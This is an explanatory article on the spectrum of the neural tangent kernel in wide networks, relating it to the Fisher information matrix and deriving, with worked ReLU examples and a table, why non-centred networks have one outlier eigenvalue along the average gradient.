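# The spectrum of the neural tangent kernel in wide networks, and its outlier eigenvalues

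## What is the neural tangent kernel, and in what sense is it a metric?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix that describes how a neural network's outputs change during training by gradient descent. Each entry corresponds to a pair of training examples and measures how strongly a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the matrix in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, in very wide networks, it stops depending on the random starting weights and hardly changes during training. Training such a network then amounts to solving a linear equation, which is why so much of the theory of wide networks relies on this matrix.

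In that equation, the matrix's eigenvalues determine how fast different parts of the training error shrink. In most wide networks, a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, found this pattern in both the NTK and the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how far apart two models are. As their title suggests, they treat the NTK as a variant of a metric, a rule for measuring distance. The term is accurate as long as we specify what is being measured and in which space.

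### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A fully connected network passes an input x, a list of M₀ numbers, through L layers. Layer l multiplies the list from the layer below by a table of weights Wˡ, adds a list of biases bˡ, and applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to each entry:

uˡ = Wˡ hˡ⁻¹ + bˡ,  hˡ = φ(uˡ),  h⁰ = x

A common choice of φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer doesn't apply φ, so the network's output is f(x) = uᴸ, a list of C numbers. The L − 1 layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the number of entries in a hidden layer is its width, M. The weights and biases together form the parameter vector θ, which has P entries. In a network with several hidden layers, P grows roughly as the square of M.

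Training starts from random parameters and a set of N examples, each an input xₙ with a target yₙ. The squared loss adds up the misses:

E(θ) = (1/2N) Σₙ ‖yₙ − f(xₙ)‖²

The gradient ∇E lists the derivative of E with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which E increases fastest. At each step, gradient descent subtracts η∇E from the parameters θ, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. When η is small enough, the steps closely follow a smooth path called the gradient flow, dθ/dt = −η∇E, with t counting steps. Most of the theory uses the flow because calculus applies to it directly.

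A vector v is an eigenvector of a square matrix A if A only stretches it, so that Av = λv. The stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum of A. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any vector is therefore a sum of n components, one along each eigenvector, and A multiplies each component by the corresponding eigenvalue.

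### From parameters to outputs

The vector f contains the C outputs on each of the N training examples, so it has CN entries, and the vector y contains the corresponding targets. The Jacobian J is the CN × P matrix of derivatives of f with respect to θ. Each row is the parameter gradient of one output on one example. (Karakida and colleagues use the transpose.) A small parameter step dθ changes the outputs by df = J dθ.

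The chain rule now gives the gradient of the loss as −(1/N) Jᵀ(y − f). Gradient flow therefore moves the parameters by

dθ/dt = (η/N) Jᵀ(y − f)

and multiplying both sides by J gives the motion of the outputs:

df/dt = (η/N) J Jᵀ (y − f) = (η/N) Θ (y − f),  with Θ = J Jᵀ

The NTK is the symmetric CN × CN matrix Θ whose entries are the inner products of pairs of rows of J. If two examples have parameter gradients that point the same way, a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. A step on one example does not change the output on the other, to first order, if their gradients are perpendicular.

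This derivation does not assume a wide network. The equation holds throughout gradient flow for any network with differentiable outputs, but J depends on θ, so Θ changes during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same equation from ordinary least squares, where this change does not occur. When gradient flow minimises ½‖Ax − b‖² over x, the residual r = Ax − b obeys dr/dt = −AAᵀr, where A is a fixed data matrix. The number of parameters does not appear in this equation. Convergence depends on whether the rows of A are independent enough to correct the residual in every direction it can point. A neural network with a constant Θ is the same problem with J in place of A.

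So suppose that Θ is constant. Let vᵢ be its eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let eᵢ = vᵢᵀ(y − f) be the share of the error along vᵢ. Each share obeys its own equation, deᵢ/dt = −(ηλᵢ/N) eᵢ, whose solution is

eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt/N)

The part of the error along an eigenvector of Θ shrinks quickly if the eigenvalue is large, slowly if it is small, and not at all if it is zero. For example, with two examples and one output, Θ might have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the error that the two examples have in common decays at three times the rate of the error by which they differ.

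Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues of the kernel for a network of width 10,000 on 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After division by N, they were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. With a learning rate of 1, the error along the first eigenvector would halve in about 15 steps, along the second in about 640 and along the third in about 890. The first eigenvector took almost the same value on every image. Stronger biases widened the gap between the first and second eigenvalues about tenfold.

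They also checked the decay law. They chose a target that differed from the network's starting function only along the second eigenvector, so in theory the network would follow a straight path to the target at a known exponential rate. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all deviated from the straight path, but the wider ones deviated less, and their decay curves were closer to the predicted one. The narrow networks reached the target sooner than the wide ones, which surprised them. They suggest that the kernel of a narrow network grows during training, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

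### The limit of infinite width

The result that made the constant-Θ equation useful has two parts. Jacot and colleagues draw every parameter independently from a standard Gaussian. Inside the network, they multiply each weight matrix by 1/√width and the biases by a constant β. This is the NTK parameterisation. The standard parameterisation instead gives the weights themselves a variance proportional to 1/width and trains them directly. As the hidden widths go to infinity, the random matrix Θ at initialisation converges to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs, the depth, φ, and the scales of the random weights and biases.

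A recursion over layers computes the limit. It needs the covariance Σˡ(x, x′) between the values that a unit in layer l takes, before φ, on two inputs x and x′. In the limit these values are Gaussian, and

Σ¹(x, x′) = xᵀx′/M₀ + β²

Σˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = E[φ(g)φ(g′)] + β²

where (g, g′) is a Gaussian pair with mean zero and the variances and covariance that Σˡ assigns to x and x′. Write Σ̇ˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = E[φ′(g)φ′(g′)] for the same average with the derivative of φ. The kernel then follows from

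Θ¹ = Σ¹,  Θˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = Θˡ(x, x′) Σ̇ˡ⁺¹(x, x′) + Σˡ⁺¹(x, x′)

The second term comes from the parameters of the newest layer, whose gradients are the activations that feed into it, plus the bias. The first term comes from all the layers below, whose gradients are multiplied by φ′ each time they pass through φ, by the chain rule. In a finite network, both terms contain sums over hidden units with random weights. As the width grows, the law of large numbers makes these sums converge to the averages above, and the randomness disappears. If the network has C outputs, each output gets the same kernel, and the entries that link different outputs are zero.

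The kernel can be computed by hand for one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases and two perpendicular inputs, each with squared length M₀. Σ¹ is then 1 for an input with itself and 0 for the pair. For the diagonal entry, the first term is 1 × ½, because a standard Gaussian is positive half the time, and the second is the average of φ(g)², which is also ½, so the entry is 1. For the pair, the first term is 0 because Σ¹ is 0. Since g and g′ are independent, the second term, the average of φ(g)φ(g′), is the square of the mean of φ(g), which is 1/(2π). The kernel entry for the two inputs is therefore positive, about 0.16, even though they are perpendicular.

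The other part of the result is that, for any finite training time, Θ stays at its initial limit as the widths go to infinity, and the outputs follow the linear equation. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but there are so many units that their combined effect on the output does not shrink. The proof takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time and assumes that φ has a bounded second derivative. ReLU does not satisfy this, but Jacot and colleagues suspected that the smoothness was only a convenience and used ReLU in their experiments. In one experiment with four-layer networks, 200 training steps visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 and left it almost fixed at width 10,000. In *Wide neural networks*, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2023) later removed the limit on training time for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They bounded the kernel's drift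 at all times by a quantity that falls only slightly more slowly than √(log M / M).

### The metric on parameter space

In geometry a metric is a rule that assigns a squared length to every small step away from a point. Parameter space has an obvious one, the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates. The outputs supply another. Call a parameter step long if it changes the outputs a lot, and average the squared change over the training examples:

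(1/N) ‖f(θ + dθ) − f(θ)‖² ≈ (1/N) ‖J dθ‖² = dθᵀ F dθ,  with F = JᵀJ/N

For squared loss, the P-by-P matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the average squared change in the outputs divided by the squared length of a small step in that direction. The network is therefore more sensitive to parameter changes along directions with larger eigenvalues.

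A proper metric gives every non-zero step a positive length, but F usually does not. Its rank, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, is at most the smaller of P and CN, so when P exceeds CN there are at least P − CN independent directions in which a step has length zero. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) studies digit classifiers with two hidden ReLU layers and 10 outputs, using 10,000 images to probe each one, so CN = 100,000. At width 160 a network has 152,970 parameters, so there are at least 52,970 independent directions in which a small step changes none of these outputs to first order.

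At width 96 the same network has 85,642 parameters, which is fewer than CN. The counting argument no longer guarantees directions of length zero, but they still exist. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of a hidden ReLU unit by some c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function on every input. Each hidden unit therefore contributes a direction of length zero, so there are 192 of them at width 96, however many images we add. F measures steps correctly, but it is at best a degenerate metric because many different parameter vectors lie at distance zero from one another.

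### The dual matrix on the outputs

F and Θ come from the same table multiplied in opposite orders, and this ties their spectra together. If Θv = λv with λ > 0, then

F(Jᵀv) = (1/N) JᵀJJᵀv = (λ/N) Jᵀv

so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ/N. The argument also runs backwards, with J in place of Jᵀ. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to the factor N, and they differ only in how many zeros they carry. This is useful in practice. Matveev and colleagues found the leading eigenvectors of F by solving the problem on the output side and then multiplying by Jᵀ. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same swap on paper. They derived the second moment of F's spectrum from the entries of the matrix JJᵀ/N, which they called the dual of F.

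Although F and Θ share eigenvalues, they are not interchangeable. F acts on parameter steps, while Θ acts on vectors with one entry per example and output, where it is an inverse metric. The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is ∇E = −(y − f)/N, with the derivative now taken in f, so the equation for the outputs becomes df/dt = −ηΘ∇E. In a space with metric G, the direction of steepest descent is −G⁻¹∇E, so Θ takes the place of G⁻¹. When Θ has no zero eigenvalues, the metric is Θ⁻¹.

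That metric gives the squared length of the shortest parameter step that produces a given change δf in the outputs, which is δfᵀΘ⁻¹δf. In the earlier example, where Θ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), raising both outputs by one unit requires a step of squared length at least 2/3, while raising one and lowering the other by one unit requires at least 2. An output change of a given size needs a shorter parameter step when it lies along an eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue, and for the same reason gradient descent makes changes along those eigenvectors first.

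Carvalho and colleagues proved a formal version of this. They pushed the inverse of the ordinary metric on parameter space forward to function space and showed that training follows the gradient flow of the loss with respect to the resulting inverse metric. They could define this inverse metric only along the path training takes, because the function alone does not always determine it. Two parameter vectors may give the same function but different kernels.

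F pulls the ordinary length of output changes back to parameter space, and Θ pushes the inverse of the ordinary metric on parameter space forward to the outputs. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) builds both the metric and the kernel from products of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to each parameter. Averaging the products over the data gives the metric, and summing the products over the parameters gives the kernel. In a simpler setting, with fixed random hidden weights, *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) identifies the Fisher metric with the usual mean-square distance between functions, restricted to the functions that the network can represent.

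Calling the NTK "a metric on parameter space" is therefore shorthand. The metric on parameter space is F, which is degenerate. The NTK is its dual and acts as an inverse metric on outputs. The literature uses these terms loosely, and Matveev and colleagues, for instance, call the NTK a metric on function space. This doesn't matter for the size of eigenvalues, since the non-zero eigenvalues of F and Θ agree up to a factor of N. It does matter for interpreting eigenvectors, since an eigenvector of F is a direction of change in the weights, while an eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors across the training set.

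### Changing the units of a parameter

The eigenvalues of F depend on the units of the parameters, which have no effect on the function the network computes. Two parameters and one example are enough to show this. Let f(x) = w₂φ(w₁x), where φ is the ReLU function, and take x = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. Near this point f = w₁w₂, so J has the single row (w₂, w₁) = (1, 1). Every entry of F is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (1, −1), in which one weight rises as the other falls and their product does not change to first order.

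Now we can replace w₁ with 10ω₁ and treat ω₁ as the parameter. Setting ω₁ = 0.1 keeps the weight at 1, so the function is the same at every input. But a unit step in ω₁ has ten times the effect of a unit step in w₁, so J becomes (10, 1). F then has rows (100, 10) and (10, 1), and its eigenvalues are 101 and 0. Θ, which is a single number here, also goes from 2 to 101.

The change of units preserves the lengths that F assigns. For example, a step of 0.1 in w₁ is a step of 0.01 in ω₁, and F gives both the squared length 0.01. The change also preserves the rank of F but not its eigenvalues, because they compare length according to F with ordinary length in the coordinates, which depends on the units. It affects gradient descent too, because the algorithm steps along the gradient in whatever coordinates the programmer has chosen. At the same learning rate, the error initially decays about fifty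 times as fast in the new units. The standard and NTK parameterisations differ by a rescaling of this kind, with a factor that depends on the width.

The eigenvalue can also change when the units stay the same. Moving (w₁, w₂) from (1, 1) to (2, ½) gives the same function, because doubling ReLU's input doubles its output. But J becomes (½, 2), and the non-zero eigenvalue rises from 2 to 4.25. Matveev and colleagues state the general rule that if a positive diagonal matrix D rescales the parameters from θ to Dθ without changing the function, then F becomes D⁻¹FD⁻¹. The example also supports the caveat of Carvalho and colleagues, since the same function has two different kernels.

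Specifying the reference length explicitly makes the eigenvalues independent of the units. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) proves this for the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If G is the chosen metric and transforms along with the coordinates, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same. The same algebra works for F. In the example, the ordinary metric in (w₁, w₂) becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1 in (ω₁, w₂). Multiplying F on the left by the inverse of this matrix gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (10, 1), whose eigenvalues are again 2 and 0. Natural gradient descent uses F itself as the reference. Ordinary gradient descent uses the plain coordinates, so any statement about how large the outliers of F or Θ are depends on the parameterisation, even if it is not stated.

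### Divergence and curvature

F gets the name "Fisher information" from statistics, where the network defines a probability model in which the target equals f(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each output. The squared loss is then the average negative log-probability of the targets, up to a constant. The model's Fisher information matrix is the average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ, with targets drawn from the model itself. Here ∇log p = Σₖ (yₖ − fₖ)∇fₖ. The noise terms yₖ − fₖ are independent and have variance 1, so averaging over them leaves JᵀJ/N.

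The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how well one distribution can be distinguished from another using data. For two Gaussians of equal variance, it is proportional to the squared distance between their means. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) uses this relation to connect squared error with the Fisher matrix. The constant is ½ when the variance is 1, so the divergence between the model at θ and the model at θ + dθ is about ½ dθᵀF dθ. This agrees with the general formula in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). Both papers by Karakida and colleagues leave out the ½, but this omission does not affect their results on eigenvalues.

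*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out that different fields use the names "Fisher" and "empirical Fisher" for different matrices. Karakida and colleagues call F empirical because it averages over the training inputs instead of the full input distribution. Many machine-learning papers reserve the word for a matrix that also replaces targets sampled from the model with the observed targets. For squared loss, this second matrix shrinks to zero as the network fits its data, while F does not.

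F is also close to the curvature of the loss. Differentiating E twice gives the Hessian

H = F − (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ (yₙₖ − fₖ(xₙ)) ∇²fₖ(xₙ)

The second term weights the curvature of each output by the remaining error, so H equals F once the network fits every training target exactly. Before that, they can differ greatly. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), f = 1, so H and F coincide if the target is 1. If the target is 4, the rows of H are (1, −2) and (−2, 1), with eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and 3 along (1, −1). The loss then curves downward along (1, 1), the only eigendirection to which F assigns nonzero length, and most steeply upward along (1, −1), to which F assigns zero length. F has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot represent downward curvature.

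Matveev and colleagues avoid the error term by using a trained network's current outputs as fixed targets. They then consider how fast the squared loss grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. The error at the trained parameters is zero, so the Hessian of this loss there is exactly F, regardless of the original labels or how badly the network fits them.

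## Why does one eigenvalue separate from the rest?

On the MNIST images, the largest kernel eigenvalue that Jacot and colleagues measured was about 42 times the second, and its eigenvector took nearly the same value on every image. Linear regression produces the same pattern when its inputs have a non-zero mean, and the explanation in that case is short. It also applies to wide networks, because each hidden layer's activations are inputs to the next layer and usually have a non-zero mean, even when the hidden layer's own inputs have a mean of zero.

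### Linear regression on inputs with a non-zero mean

For a linear model f(x) = wᵀx with M₀ inputs and the squared loss, the gradient of f with respect to w is x, so each row of the Jacobian J holds the inputs of one example. The (i, j) entry of F = JᵀJ/N is then the average of xᵢxⱼ over the examples. Since f is linear in w, F is also the exact Hessian of the loss.

Suppose the M₀ inputs vary independently, each with mean m and variance v. As the number of examples grows, every diagonal entry of F approaches the mean square of an input, v + m², and every off-diagonal entry approaches the product of two means, m². Each row of the limiting matrix sums to M₀m² + v, so the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. Any nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue v, because the m² terms cancel. There are M₀ − 1 independent vectors of this kind,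 so only one eigenvalue grows with the number of inputs.

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, used this spectrum to calculate how long a simple network takes to learn and to argue for centring the inputs. For example, a hundred independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability have mean ½ and variance ¼, which gives one eigenvalue of 25.25 and ninety-nine of 0.25. Recoding every 0 as −1 changes the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so all hundred eigenvalues become 1.

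These values assume far more examples than inputs. In *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, the same three researchers let the number of examples N and the number of inputs M₀ grow at a fixed ratio r = N/M₀. The eigenvalues below the largest then spread over a band from v(1 − √r)²/r to v(1 + √r)²/r, and if N is smaller than M₀, another M₀ − N eigenvalues are zero. With v = 1 and four examples per input, the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The mean m affects only the isolated eigenvalue, which is still of order M₀. Simulations with 200 zero-mean inputs already matched the predicted band well.

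Their extension to multi-layer networks was informal. They treated each unit as minimising a local objective whose Hessian involves the covariance matrix of the activations it receives from the layer below. If those activations have a non-zero mean, this Hessian has an eigenvalue proportional to the number of units feeding into that unit. This would explain why, as practitioners had already noticed, networks with the tanh activation, which ranges from −1 to 1, learned faster than networks with the logistic function, which ranges from 0 to 1.

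Measurements on multi-layer networks fitted this picture. According to Karakida and colleagues, LeCun and co-authors reported very large eigenvalues of the Hessian in a 1998 guide to backpropagation and nicknamed them "big killers". In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the Hessian before and after training and found a bulk of eigenvalues concentrated around zero, with others scattered away from it. The bulk reflected how overparameterised the network was, and the scattered eigenvalues depended on the input data. When Karakida and colleagues published their derivation for a deep non-linear network in 2018, they knew of no earlier one.

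### A matrix with two different entries

The NTK of the linear model has a similar form. Its entry for examples n and m is xₙᵀxₘ. When there are many inputs, this is close to M₀(v + m²) on the diagonal and M₀m² elsewhere, so Θ also contains only two different numbers. Call the diagonal entry a and the off-diagonal entry b. Then

Θ = (a − b) I + b 11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of N ones. Every row sums to a + (N − 1)b, so the constant vector is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. For a vector whose entries sum to zero, the term with 11ᵀ vanishes, which leaves the eigenvalue a − b for the other N − 1 directions. The two-example kernel from the previous section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), is the case a = 2 and b = 1, and its eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

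The gap between the two eigenvalues is Nb, so if b is positive, one eigenvalue separates from the rest as the number of examples grows. We still need to show that a wide random network has a kernel of this form, and to find b.

### Forward and backward overlaps

Consider a network with one output, hidden layers of equal width M, and a large input dimension M₀. The weights into each layer have variance σ² divided by the width of the layer below, and the biases have variance β². Every input vector has squared length M₀, and different input vectors are uncorrelated. Independent Gaussian inputs, which Karakida and colleagues use, approximately satisfy both input conditions because M₀ is large.

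Let δᵢˡ be the derivative of the output with respect to uᵢˡ, the value of unit i in layer l before the activation function. The weight Wᵢⱼˡ affects the output only through uᵢˡ, where it multiplies the activation hⱼˡ⁻¹. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼˡ = δᵢˡ hⱼˡ⁻¹

Now take two examples, n and m, multiply their derivatives, and add up over all the weights in the layer. The double sum factors into two single sums:

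Σᵢⱼ δᵢˡ(n) hⱼˡ⁻¹(n) δᵢˡ(m) hⱼˡ⁻¹(m) = [Σᵢ δᵢˡ(n) δᵢˡ(m)] × [Σⱼ hⱼˡ⁻¹(n) hⱼˡ⁻¹(m)]

This holds exactly at any width. The sum over δ is the backward overlap of the two examples, written q̃ˡ. The sum over h, divided by the width of its layer, is their forward overlap, written q̂ˡ⁻¹. In a very wide network, each overlap has only two possible values per layer. Subscript 1 marks the value for an example with itself, and subscript 2 marks the value for any two different examples.

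The forward overlaps start from the inputs, where q̂₁⁰ = 1 and q̂₂⁰ = 0, and follow the recursion for Σˡ in the previous section, with the weight variance σ² now included. The variance q₁ˡ of a unit's value uᵢˡ and its covariance q₂ˡ between two examples are

q₁ˡ = σ² q̂₁ˡ⁻¹ + β²,  q₂ˡ = σ² q̂₂ˡ⁻¹ + β²

and the activation function turns them into the overlaps of the next layer:

q̂₁ˡ = E[φ(g)²],  q̂₂ˡ = E[φ(g)φ(g′)]

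Here (g, g′) is a Gaussian pair with mean zero, variance q₁ˡ and covariance q₂ˡ.

The backward overlaps start from the output. Since f = uᴸ, its derivative with respect to uᴸ is 1 on every example, so q̃₁ᴸ = q̃₂ᴸ = 1. One layer down, the chain rule gives δᵢˡ = φ′(uᵢˡ) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹ δⱼˡ⁺¹. When we multiply this expression for two examples and average over the weights, the products of two different weights average to zero, and each squared weight averages to σ²/M. What is left is

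q̃₁ˡ = σ² q̃₁ˡ⁺¹ E[φ′(g)²],  q̃₂ˡ = σ² q̃₂ˡ⁺¹ E[φ′(g)φ′(g′)]

with (g, g′) taken from layer l.

To get the kernel, we add up the layers. The NTK parameterisation multiplies the derivative with respect to each weight by σ/√width, so the weights of layer l contribute σ² q̃ˡ q̂ˡ⁻¹ to a kernel entry. It multiplies the derivative with respect to each bias by β, so the biases contribute β² q̃ˡ. The two contributions add up to q̃ˡ qˡ, and

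a = Σₗ q̃₁ˡ q₁ˡ,  b = Σₗ q̃₂ˡ q₂ˡ

with l running from 1 to L. These sums depend on the activation function, the depth and the two variances, but not on which examples we picked. In the standard parameterisation, a layer's weights contribute q̃ˡ q̂ˡ⁻¹ times the width of the layer below, next to which the contribution of the biases is negligible.

### The independence assumption

The backward recursion averages over the weights Wˡ⁺¹ as if δˡ⁺¹ were independent of them. This step needs justification, because δˡ⁺¹ contains φ′(uˡ⁺¹), and uˡ⁺¹ depends on Wˡ⁺¹ through the forward pass.

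In 2018 Karakida and colleagues assumed independence, as had earlier studies of deep random networks, whose results agreed well with experiments. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) state the assumption more concretely in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, where they assume that one may replace each weight matrix in the backward pass with a fresh random copy. They report that Greg Yang had proved the assumption unnecessary for these recursions as long as the derivative of φ grows no faster than a polynomial, a condition that ReLU, tanh and the logistic function all meet.

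The recursions give the overlaps at infinite width. In a finite network, the overlaps deviate from these values by an amount that shrinks like 1/√M under the independence assumption, and Karakida and colleagues measured the same rate in random networks. Errors of this size in all N² entries of Θ can shift an eigenvalue by at most about N/√M. The top eigenvalue is roughly Nb, so its relative error is small in a wide network, however many examples there are. The other eigenvalues all equal a − b at infinite width. Once N is much larger than √M, the possible shift exceeds this value, so they may spread out.

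### A network with one hidden ReLU layer

Let the network have one hidden layer of ReLU units, weight variance 2/width and no biases, so that L = 2, σ² = 2 and β = 0. The factor 2 is a common choice for ReLU because it keeps the size of the activations steady from layer to layer.

Before ReLU, the hidden units have variance q₁¹ = 2 × 1 = 2 and covariance q₂¹ = 2 × 0 = 0 between two examples. Because the variance is now 2, the ReLU averages from the previous section double, giving the forward overlaps q̂₁¹ = 1 and q̂₂¹ = 1/π. These give q₁² = 2 and q₂² = 2/π at the output.

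In the backward direction, q̃₁² = q̃₂² = 1. One layer down, q̃₁¹ = 2 × ½ = 1 and q̃₂¹ = 2 × ¼ = ½, because two independent Gaussian values are both positive only a quarter of the time. The kernel entries are

a = 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4

b = ½ × 0 + 1 × 2/π = 2/π ≈ 0.637

These are four times the values of 1 and 1/(2π) from the previous section, where σ² was 1, because doubling σ² doubles the output and its gradients. The eigenvalues are 4 + (N − 1) × 2/π for the constant vector and 4 − 2/π for everything else:

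| Examples N | Top eigenvalue | Each of the other N − 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.0 | 3.36 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 640.0 | 3.36 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 6,369.6 | 3.36 | 1,894 |

N vectors can be mutually perpendicular only in a space of at least N dimensions, so the case in the last row requires at least 10,000 input dimensions as well as a very wide hidden layer.

Calculating only the average eigenvalue would miss the outlier. The eigenvalues of Θ add up to 4N, the sum of its diagonal entries. At N = 1,000, the top eigenvalue makes up only 16% of that sum but 97% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues used the same contrast in 2018, when they found that the average eigenvalue of F was tiny but the variance was not. They concluded that at least one eigenvalue had to be huge, and then calculated it.

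In this example b comes entirely from the output weights, because the inputs are uncorrelated and so the hidden weights contribute nothing. Training the output weights is a linear regression on the hidden activations, which have mean 1/√π ≈ 0.56 and variance 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. Le Cun and colleagues solved this case, with m² = 1/π.

Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi (2021), in *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks*, derived the outlier differently, from the Fisher matrix of the output weights alone. Each entry is an average product of two ReLU activations, so it cannot be negative. The Perron–Frobenius theorem therefore guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector with no negative entries. Moving the output weights along this eigenvector cannot lower the output on any example. Below the top eigenvalue they found two further clusters of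 eigenvalues, and the rows of the first-layer weight matrix span the eigenvectors of the larger cluster. Numerical calculations with about 10,000 hidden units approximately confirmed this description. The idealised kernel above has no such clusters because its inputs are all uncorrelated.

### The average gradient

The outlier's eigenvector on the output side is the constant vector. To find the matching direction in parameter space, we multiply it by Jᵀ, which adds up the parameter gradients of all the examples. The outlier direction of F is therefore the average gradient,

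ḡ = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(xₙ)

Karakida and colleagues proved this for wide non-centred networks of any depth. If the network has several outputs, each output has its own average gradient.

The squared length of ḡ is the sum of all the entries of Θ divided by N², or (a + (N − 1)b)/N, which equals the outlier eigenvalue of F. We can think of each example's gradient as the sum of a part shared by all examples, with squared length b, and an individual part, with squared length a − b, that is perpendicular to all the other parts. Averaging N gradients shrinks the squared length of the individual parts to (a − b)/N but leaves the shared part unchanged. In the ReLU example with 1,000 images, single gradients have squared length 4 and their average has squared length 0.64. If the gradients had no shared part, the average would have squared length 0.004.

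In this example, a step of length 1 along ḡ raises each of the 1,000 outputs by 0.80, to first order. A step of the same length along any other eigenvector of F with a non-zero eigenvalue changes the outputs by a root-mean-square amount of only 0.058, and these changes sum to zero across the examples. The network is therefore most sensitive in the direction that shifts all its outputs up or down together, much as a bias on the output unit would.

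### Centred and non-centred networks

The outlier depends on b being positive. For uncorrelated inputs, b cannot be negative, whatever the activation function. We can write the Gaussian values g and g′ each as the sum of a shared random part and an independent part. Once the shared part is fixed, φ(g) and φ(g′) are independent and have the same mean, so their average product is the square of that mean. Averaging this square over the shared part gives q̂₂ˡ, which therefore cannot be negative. The same argument with φ′ in place of φ shows that q̃₂ˡ cannot be negative either.

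The output layer's backward overlap is 1, so b is at least q₂ᴸ = σ² q̂₂ᴸ⁻¹ + β², and it is strictly positive whenever this bound is. Biases alone make the bound positive, because a bias adds the same random number to a unit's value on every example and so correlates otherwise uncorrelated examples. Consistent with this, Jacot and colleagues found that stronger biases widened the gap between the first two eigenvalues on MNIST. Without biases, the bound is positive only if the hidden activations for different examples have positive overlap, as they did in the ReLU example.

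Karakida and colleagues call a network non-centred if it has biases or if its activation function has a non-zero mean under Gaussian input. Most networks used in practice are non-centred, since most have biases, and ReLU and the logistic function both have a positive mean. A network with neither property is centred. For example, suppose φ is tanh and there are no biases. Tanh is odd (φ(−u) = −φ(u)), so its positive and negative values cancel on average. Then q̂₂¹ = 0, which makes q₂² zero, and so on up to the output. All the forward overlaps between different examples vanish, and b = 0. Θ is then a times the identity at leading order, with no outlier. The deviations of order 1/√M, which have little effect in a non-centred network, now determine the shape of the spectrum. Karakida and colleagues excluded this case from their 2018 analysis.

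Pennington and Worah (2018) solved a centred case exactly in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*. Their network has one hidden layer, no biases, and the same number n of inputs, hidden units and outputs. The weights have variance 1/n, the activation function has mean zero under Gaussian input, and F is averaged over the Gaussian input distribution instead of over N examples. As n grows, the spectrum converges to a fixed shape with a finite upper edge. With a linear activation, half of the eigenvalues of F are zero, and each of the others is the sum of two eigenvalues, one from each layer's matrix WWᵀ. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are at most 4 in the limit, so the upper edge is at 8. With a rescaled error function, which looks similar to tanh, the edge is at 7.51.

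They also calculated the edge for a ReLU function shifted down by its own mean and then rescaled, and found it at 6.38. This comparison is the most informative one for the outlier because the shifted function has the same kink as ordinary ReLU and differs from it only in mean and scale. Karakida and colleagues derived a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue for a non-centred network in the same standard parameterisation. The bound grows in proportion to the width, even when the network has as many outputs as hidden units.

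Pennington and Worah's method gives the density of eigenvalues. A single eigenvalue contributes nothing to that density in the limit of large n, so the calculation alone does not rule out an isolated eigenvalue above the edge. In the linear case, the sum of the two layers' eigenvalues does rule it out. The evidence is less direct for the other activation functions, though simulations of the error-function network at width 128 closely followed the predicted spectrum.

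### Numerical checks

To test their formulas, Karakida and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of F for random three-layer networks with one output and tanh, ReLU or linear activations, using 100 Gaussian inputs as examples. They repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds and compared the mean of the eigenvalues, the mean of their squares and the largest eigenvalue with the theory. All three agreed very well at large widths, and the mean eigenvalue agreed even in narrow networks. They also agreed when the width was fixed at 1,000 and the number of examples varied.

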